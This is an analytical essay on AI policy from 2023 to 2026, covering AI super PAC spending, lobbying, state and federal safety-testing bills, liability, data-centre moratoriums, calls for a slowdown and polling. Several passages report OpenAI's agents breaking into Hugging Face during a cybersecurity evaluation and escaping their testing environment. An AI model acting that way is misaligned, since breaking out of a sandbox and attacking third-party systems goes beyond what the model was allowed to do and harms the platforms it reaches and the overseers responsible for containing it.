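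Leading the Future and Public First had their biggest contest in June, in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and wanted AI regulation.

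In November's elections, Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, found that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs on either side in the closest races lost. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, puts the crypto and AI industries' combined spending at $250 million and concludes that most of the money in competitive races supported candidates who lost.

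The losses do not clearly show what voters think of AI policy. Democrats won control of Congress, so many Republicans, including those whom Public First supported, would have lost whoever had paid for their advertisements. But the industry seems to have become a political liability. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes part of the Democrats' success to anger over data centres, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day. AI companies have the same problem here as Airbnb, because a data centre's neighbours vote on it while most of its users live elsewhere.

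Election results also don't show how campaign money may influence legislators through fear. A legislator in another state who saw $8.1 million spent against Bores might quietly drop her own bill, and no filing would record her decision. No one can know which laws would have passed without Leading the Future.

Lobbying data have the same gap, and companies spend most when they are in danger of losing. Simply comparing spending with results can therefore make lobbying look useless, just as comparing hospital patients with everyone else can make hospitals look harmful. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington and found that the richer side won only slightly more often. They suggest that existing policy already reflects the power of the wealthy, who mostly need to prevent change. If this plausible explanation is right, money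 could matter a great deal despite its weak link to results.

### Do AI companies change the subject?

Geoff Mulgan, a British academic who once ran Tony Blair's strategy unit, thinks AI companies resist regulation more subtly. In *The AI distraction machine*, Mulgan (2026) argues that they have to describe AI as world-changing to raise capital, which makes it hard to explain why private companies should control it. He says they respond by funding ethics centres, issuing vague warnings about human extinction, and calling for regulation in public while lobbying against it in private. This leaves journalists and politicians less time for facial recognition, targeted advertising and copyright. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes a similar argument in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasting AI companies with the tobacco companies that spread doubt about the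 dangers of smoking.

OpenAI's record fits the charge of saying one thing and doing another. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential", but the AI Now Institute notes that within fifteen months he was lobbying against a minor safety provision. Brockman's donations also fit this charge, although he made them personally.

Anthropic's record fits less well with the view that AI companies only pretend to want regulation. In September 2025 it endorsed a California bill that required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The legislature passed the bill within a week, so Anthropic is unlikely to have expected it to fail. Anthropic also paid for Public First's campaigns, and that expense makes pretense less likely. Still, the bill mostly required what Anthropic said it was already doing, and a company can gain from rules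 that burden its rivals more. Anthropic's support shows that AI companies disagree about mild laws, but it doesn't show that any of them would welcome a costly one.

Mulgan's argument is hard to refute as he states it, because he can count a company's opposition to a law as blocking and its support as a feint. His claim about distraction is easier to test. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. People who read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and false information. However, members of the public can worry about both at once, while a legislative committee with time for only one AI bill a year has to choose which to address.

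Mulgan also reports that around 3,500 lobbyists work on AI in Washington, and that the industry spent over $40 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. These figures show how much companies care about the rules, but not what they asked for. The lobbyist count also presumably includes people working for hospitals, film studios and the industry's critics, since it covers everyone lobbying on AI.

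## AI companies and the range of accepted AI policy, 2023 to 2026

On 30 March 2023 a reporter asked the White House press secretary about a researcher's warning that advanced AI would kill everyone on Earth, and people in the briefing room laughed. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for AI development to slow down, and President Trump had to explain why he disagreed. Over the same years politicians considered proposals for mandatory safety testing, liability for harm caused by AI, and limits on data centres. These proposals and the slowdown had different supporters and opponents, and they did not all advance for the same reasons.

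### Safety testing and disclosure

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most powerful AI models and that independent experts should audit them. Two of the senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a plan for licensing that September. In October President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government, but President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, and since August 2025 the act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents.

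California state senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat, introduced the bill SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued them over serious harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill. Elon Musk supported it, and Anthropic wrote that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Both chambers passed it by wide margins. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that its rules depended on a model's size and cost and not on how people used it.

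A year later Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's bill on safety plans and incident reports, which Anthropic had endorsed. It left out the audits and the power to sue over harm. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with only one vote against it in the state senate. That version would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on changes that brought it close to California's law, then signed it in December.

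| Measure | Outcome | Published safety plan | Incident reports | Independent audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California SB 53 | Law, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Law, December 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act (Congress) | Introduced July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

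The stricter SB 1047 may have made SB 53 look reasonable by comparison. The academics Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047 may also have influenced him, since they recommended transparency rules much like those he later signed in SB 53. He might not have appointed them without SB 1047, so both explanations could be partly right.

Proposals for mandatory audits returned within two years of the veto, and the Illinois legislature passed a bill requiring them in the spring of 2026. Soon afterwards, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft federal law that, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, built on the Illinois requirement. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that they introduced a revised version on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party.

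According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer with revenue above $50 million that has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. The largest developers would also have to give a licensed outside organisation access to their unredacted records at any time. Each violation could cost $1 million per day.

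On 15 September OpenAI backed parts of this bill, its first support for a federal audit requirement, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Sixteen months earlier Altman had told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". Supporting audits was not a full reversal, because an audit is a lighter burden than approval. But by then two states had laws and a third had gone further. The free-market American Enterprise Institute has also come to accept part of the idea. Its report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point.

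International promises are weaker. On 9 November six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

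### Federal attempts to overrule the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for it, later said she had not known the provision was there. Once people noticed, 17 Republican governors and 40 attorneys general from both parties objected. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

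The margin of the vote overstates the opposition to the provision. Republican senator Marsha Blackburn had been negotiating a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the provision's main sponsor, until the day before the vote. She withdrew because she thought it would endanger Tennessee's protections for children and musicians. Cruz then knew he would lose and voted with the majority. The vote showed that senators did not want to be seen protecting AI companies from state law, but many would have accepted a compromise a day earlier.

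Supporters of pre-emption soon tried again. By November Republican leaders were circulating new language, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. When that failed too, Trump acted alone. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists what followed:

| Date | Federal move |
|---|---|
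| 11 December 2025 | Trump orders the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over AI laws, and withholds some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones |
| 20 March 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" |
| 1 July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission proposes a statement that a law like Colorado's is partly pre-empted already |
| 23 July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act would bar new state rules on AI developers' risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
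| 19 November 2026 | Trahan proposes a "floor", so that stricter state laws would survive |

None of these moves is a statute, and EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state law. The moves may still have had an effect. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits by Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department.

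Negotiations in Congress have shifted in the states' favour. The June draft would have blocked state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). House Democrats' commission on AI rejected it within hours, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes. Capitol Releases says the sponsors then spent seven weeks narrowing the pre-emption, and Trahan's November proposal would leave very little of it. Some Republicans also dislike pre-emption, and Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Chip Roy, a conservative from Texas, rejects it outright. The window has moved against the companies in this dispute since May 2025, though partly because Democrats won the House.

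### Liability

People injured by a product can usually sue its maker, even without a law about AI. The dispute is over whether an AI model counts as a product, and whether its developer should have extra duties or special protection.

The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in September 2022 and abandoned it in February 2025, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. A broader directive that treats software as a product is due to take effect in member states on 9 December 2026. In the US Senate, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in June 2023 to deny AI companies the immunity that websites have for what users post. That December, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill without a recorded vote, but Cruz objected. In 2025 Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin proposed letting people sue AI developers under product liability law. Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, proposed instead to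 shield developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed enough about their models. Neither bill became law.

California went further in October 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI liability. One lets people sue the operator of a companion chatbot if the operator breaks safety rules and they are harmed. The other stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm on its own.

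Courts can also extend liability without legislators. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue Character.AI over her son's suicide on the theory that its chatbot was a defective product. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). California's attorney general is elected, so the lawsuit suggests that suing the best-known AI company is politically safe there, though it is weaker evidence about the rest of the country.

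In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) argues that federal law already forbids malicious hacking, so new statutes would be an empty gesture while federal prosecutors decline to enforce existing ones. He is a lawyer for plaintiffs in eight copyright cases against AI companies, so he has an interest in litigation. His argument applies only to federal enforcement, and California's lawsuit shows that a state can act without waiting for federal prosecutors.

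### Limits on data centres

In 2019, before most people had heard of generative AI, Amsterdam paused new data centres because existing ones were using up land and electricity. In the United States, opposition was local until December 2025, when more than 200 environmental groups asked Congress for a national moratorium and Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed the idea. No head of a large AI company seems to have joined the call, though Microsoft promised in January 2026 to pay enough for electricity to cover what its data centres cost the grid.

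In July 2026, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on data centres, lasting up to a year (ABC News, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*, 2026). Law360's *NY Gov. Signs Data Center Moratorium Executive Order* explains that Governor Hochul imposed it by pausing environmental permits for the largest projects, which did not require a vote in the legislature. Hochul was up for re-election that November and evidently did not expect to lose the governorship over the order, which is Lehman's test for whether a policy is inside the Overton window. Local voters later rejected data centres in almost every place that held a vote on them.

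On 16 September the House also passed a bill that would require state regulators to consider charging data centres the full cost of the new power they need, though regulators could still decide against it. Bills about AI itself had made less progress. A day later, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

### A slowdown or a pause

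In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if developers refused. Early signatories included two company heads, Elon Musk and Emad Mostaque, who then ran Stability AI. No large developer paused, and Musk announced his own AI company that July.

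In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it. The statement contained no specific policy proposal, which presumably made it easier to sign.

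Talk of catastrophe then became less common, a decline that resembles Downs's issue-attention cycle, in which public interest in a problem fades even if the problem remains unsolved. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. Amodei complained in an essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) that people had exaggerated the risks in 2023 and 2024 and were now neglecting them, although real danger was closer.

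Calls for a halt continued outside government. In October 2025 an unusually mixed group, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Two months later Sanders endorsed a data centre moratorium, partly to slow AI down, which made him one of the first members of Congress to support anything like a pause.

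In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down, which Altman and Musk quickly endorsed. Trump responded within two days. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". He blamed "negative forces" for raising the subject and, according to *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (MPR News, 2026), thought the warnings were exaggerated. He rejected a slowdown but not all rules, saying that "we can put guardrails". According to IAPP, he had signed an order in June that seemed to favour more oversight of the most powerful models, at least for national security.

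Congress has never voted on a general pause. However, three Republicans and three Democrats have sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a single AI model in an emergency. The suspension could last 45 days if the model seemed to pose an imminent catastrophic risk, and a renewable 90 days after a formal finding.

Newspapers also print calls to shut down all AI research. Butterick answers one in The New York Times that listed this as the obvious solution but conceded that it would have ruinous side effects. He objects that no country would make itself poorer while its rivals carried on, that powerful models are already free to download, and that nobody has ever banned a technology worldwide in advance. The last point is a little too strong, because governments agreed in 1995 to ban blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in war. But few armies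 wanted that weapon, so the ban is a poor guide to banning research on which companies have spent a trillion dollars.

### Where the proposals stand

Treviño gave no rule for telling the rungs of his ladder apart, so the table below uses the following criteria. A proposal counts as policy if it is law, and as sensible if politicians of both parties sponsor it and large companies accept at least some of it. It counts as acceptable if prominent politicians or company heads support it without obvious harm to their standing, and as radical if only a few of them support it.

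| Proposal | First serious version | Early backing | Votes and laws | Rung in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and disclosure | Altman's testimony, May 2023 | Hawley and Blumenthal, September 2023 | EU, California, New York, Illinois | Policy there, sensible in Congress |
| Liability | European Commission, September 2022 | Hawley and Blumenthal, June 2023 | EU product rules, two California laws | Policy there, acceptable in Congress |
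| Limits on data centres | Amsterdam, 2019 | Sanders, December 2025 | New York's order, local votes | Policy in New York; a national moratorium is radical |
| Slowdown or pause | Open letter, March 2023 | Musk and Mostaque, March 2023; Sanders, December 2025 | None | A voluntary slowdown is acceptable; a compulsory general halt is radical |

Another observer could place several of these proposals one step higher or lower on the scale. For example, whether a national data centre moratorium is radical or acceptable depends on how many senators must support a proposal before it counts as acceptable.

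### What Americans told pollsters

Hendrix collected five national polls from 2026 in which 55 to 77 per cent of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop.

| Pollster and date | Question | Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too quickly | 59% | 64% | 54% |
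| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | What should US AI companies do about the speed of research and development? | Slow down or stop | 55% | 68% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | Should AI companies stop or slow down developing powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated"? | Slow down or stop | 77% | Not published | Not published |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Is AI technology developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | Too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
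| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | Too quickly | 71% | 82% | 59% |

The CBS and Quinnipiac polls were about a week apart, but their results differ by 22 points, roughly five times what sampling error would usually produce. Campaigners on either side can therefore cite the poll that suits them. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful" systems and offered evaluating their safety as a reason to wait. In its poll, 30 per cent chose a complete stop, compared with 12 per cent in the CBS poll.

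None of the five questions asks what the government should do, so they do not directly measure policy preferences. A person may think AI is moving too fast and still not trust Congress to slow it down. A better measure comes from Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security. In spring 2025 they found that 80 per cent of Americans, including 79 per cent of Republicans, wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly.

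Polls found majority support for a pause in AI development as early as April 2023. That month, days after the open letter calling for a pause, YouGov told more than 20,000 Americans about the letter and asked whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Sixty-nine per cent said yes, though mentioning that technology leaders had signed the letter probably increased support. When the research group Rethink Priorities presented arguments on both sides the same month, 51 per cent supported a pause and 25 per cent opposed it. In Pew's surveys, which use the same wording each time, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023, and was still 50 per cent in June 2025.

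Most of the measurable change in opinion happened in 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, while most of the laws and the companies' changes of position came in 2025 and 2026. A steady shift in what voters wanted cannot explain that timing. As with drink-driving, a majority seems to have wanted regulation long before politicians did much about it.

The parties have probably moved apart on AI. Pew found Republicans and Democrats almost equally concerned in 2025, at 50 and 51 per cent. In Fox's poll the next January, Democrats were 10 points more likely to say AI was moving too quickly, and in the three polls taken after Trump's rejection that give party figures, the gap was between 22 and 27 points. The questions differ, so wording may explain part of the change. But Hendrix cites a Washington Post report that Democrats were attacking the administration for resisting regulation, and voters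 often follow their party once it takes a side. AI may be ceasing to be a hard issue in Culpepper and Lee's sense.

Low salience weakens the position of anyone who wants an AI law. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, observes that AI was rarely the headline issue of the midterm campaign, though its salience may be rising. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, describes neighbours at an ordinary Saturday meeting with their congresswoman in New Jersey asking about data centres and machines that improve themselves. But people who attend such meetings care more about politics than most. Trump cannot run again, so he can ignore the majority who would prefer that he slow AI down. Republican legislators seeking re-election have to guess how many of those people would vote on the issue.

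### Experiments with warnings about AI

*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports that warnings of extinction do not make people worry less about present harms. Participants in the United States and Britain saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present effects on society or praised its benefits. Whichever headlines they saw, they worried more about present harms, such as lost jobs, than about extinction.

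The record of new laws is more useful than any survey for judging whether warnings of extinction distract legislators. In autumn 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, on catastrophic risk, and the law on companion chatbots within about two weeks of each other. Congress has passed no law on catastrophic risk, but in April 2025 it passed one against intimate images published without consent, including those made with AI. If talk of extinction has distracted legislators, it has not stopped them from acting on some present harms first. Mulgan could reply that they have still not dealt with facial recognition and targeted advertising.

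Hoes and Gilardi measured worry, which may not lead to support for a law. Most Australians who became furious with their banks did not want different rules. In the 2021 experiment on messages from officials and charities, general warnings about technology companies also had no detectable effect, whereas articles about particular misdeeds usually did. If AI is similar, the break-in at Hugging Face should have persuaded more people than executives' essays did. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to read either a report of the break-in or Amodei's warning. They could also vary who gives the warning, since readers may believe a retired professor but discount the same words from a chief executive.

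### Critics, incidents, jobs and electricity

The July break-in could not have caused the California and New York laws, the Illinois vote or the first draft of the federal bill, because all of them came before it. It did help the sponsors argue for the federal bill. When they introduced it, the Republican Erin Houchin said in a statement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that an AI system had escaped its developer's testing environment "just this week", and that the public should hear about such incidents. This is close to what Kingdon describes, where a proposal already exists when a problem arises that justifies it. The break-in may also have pushed OpenAI to support audits in September, although by then the company also had Amodei's essay and several state laws to consider.

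Critics have a better claim to credit for the state laws on testing. The Center for AI Safety had organised the extinction statement, and less than a year later its lobbying arm was one of the official sponsors of SB 1047. SB 53 and the RAISE Act adopted parts of the same idea. A small group of campaigners and legislators wrote these technical bills while few voters paid attention, which is how quiet politics usually works for companies.

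People can see and hear data centres, and can blame them for their electricity bills. In July 2024 the price of generating capacity rose from about $29 to $270 per megawatt-day at an auction held by PJM, the largest American grid operator. PJM's independent monitor blamed much of the increase on data centres. Worry about electricity has spread well beyond PJM's 13 states. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2025, 61 per cent of Americans were concerned about how much electricity AI uses. Warnings about rogue AI probably contributed little to county boards' votes on data centres.

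In the same poll, even more people (71 per cent) feared that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. This may be the most widespread worry, but it has had the least visible effect on the four proposals, and audits and incident reports would not save jobs. Fear for jobs might explain why so many people want AI to slow down, but pollsters seldom ask them why.

The companies' own warnings mattered most for the slowdown. Academics and campaigners had been asking for one since 2023, with little effect on what leaders in Washington said. When the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX all asked for a slowdown in the same weekend, the president had to reply. But their warnings were partly a response to critics, the companies' own staff and the summer's incidents.

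### Whose interests do the warnings serve?

Barrett advises readers not to take the executives' warnings at face value. He calls them a "misdirection play" meant to delay government oversight and hide the executives' reluctance to regulate themselves. He argues that they ask for national or global rules that will take years when they could test more strictly today, and that if Amodei thinks companies must slow down, he should start with his own. Barrett also cites the columnist Brian Merchant, who calls such talk doom marketing because it suggests that a product that might end the world must be powerful and therefore worth buying.

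Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* shows why this suspicion is hard to dispel. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the very slow tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, and supports the comparison by saying that models now write most of the code at major AI companies, a claim that could also help sell those models. Quartz described an earlier essay of his as partly "a positioning statement".

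Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI have a financial motive for wanting a slowdown. They argue that both companies spend investors' money very quickly, so a slowdown would ease the financial pressure on them, and that an agreement among the largest companies to slow down together would look much like a cartel. They note that Altman had just put off selling shares to the public, citing safety. The delay could support either side, because a company short of money would normally want to sell shares soon, but might wait if it feared what investors would find in its accounts.

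The usual reply is that the executives believe their own warnings. Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. Wimbish and Dayen themselves quote Evan Hubinger, a senior employee at Anthropic: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" In the personal newsletter *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, saanyaojha rejects the charge that Amodei is protecting his market position and thinks he feels obliged to describe what he expects, though this is only one reader's impression. One answer to Barrett's challenge to slow down alone is that a company that did so might fall behind less careful rivals.

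An executive can sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and that his own company is the safest one to build it, and still profit from both beliefs. Some of the strongest criticism comes from people who share the fear. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, whose 2023 statement Amodei had signed, organised another statement, which called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signers included both safety researchers and people who want faster AI development, so they cannot all have wanted the same policy.

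Since executives' motives can't be observed, observers can instead check whether they accept rules that burden their companies. The record is mixed. OpenAI supports only parts of the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 committed it mostly to things it said it already did. It would be much harder to accuse a company of marketing if it supported a binding limit on its own next model, with a substantial penalty for breaking it.

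The accusation also has a political disadvantage for the critics who make it. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that in September Trump and his allies dismissed the call for a slowdown as overblown or self-serving. Barrett had used much the same argument to demand that Congress regulate the companies immediately. A voter who believes the warnings are a sales pitch could side with either Trump or Barrett.
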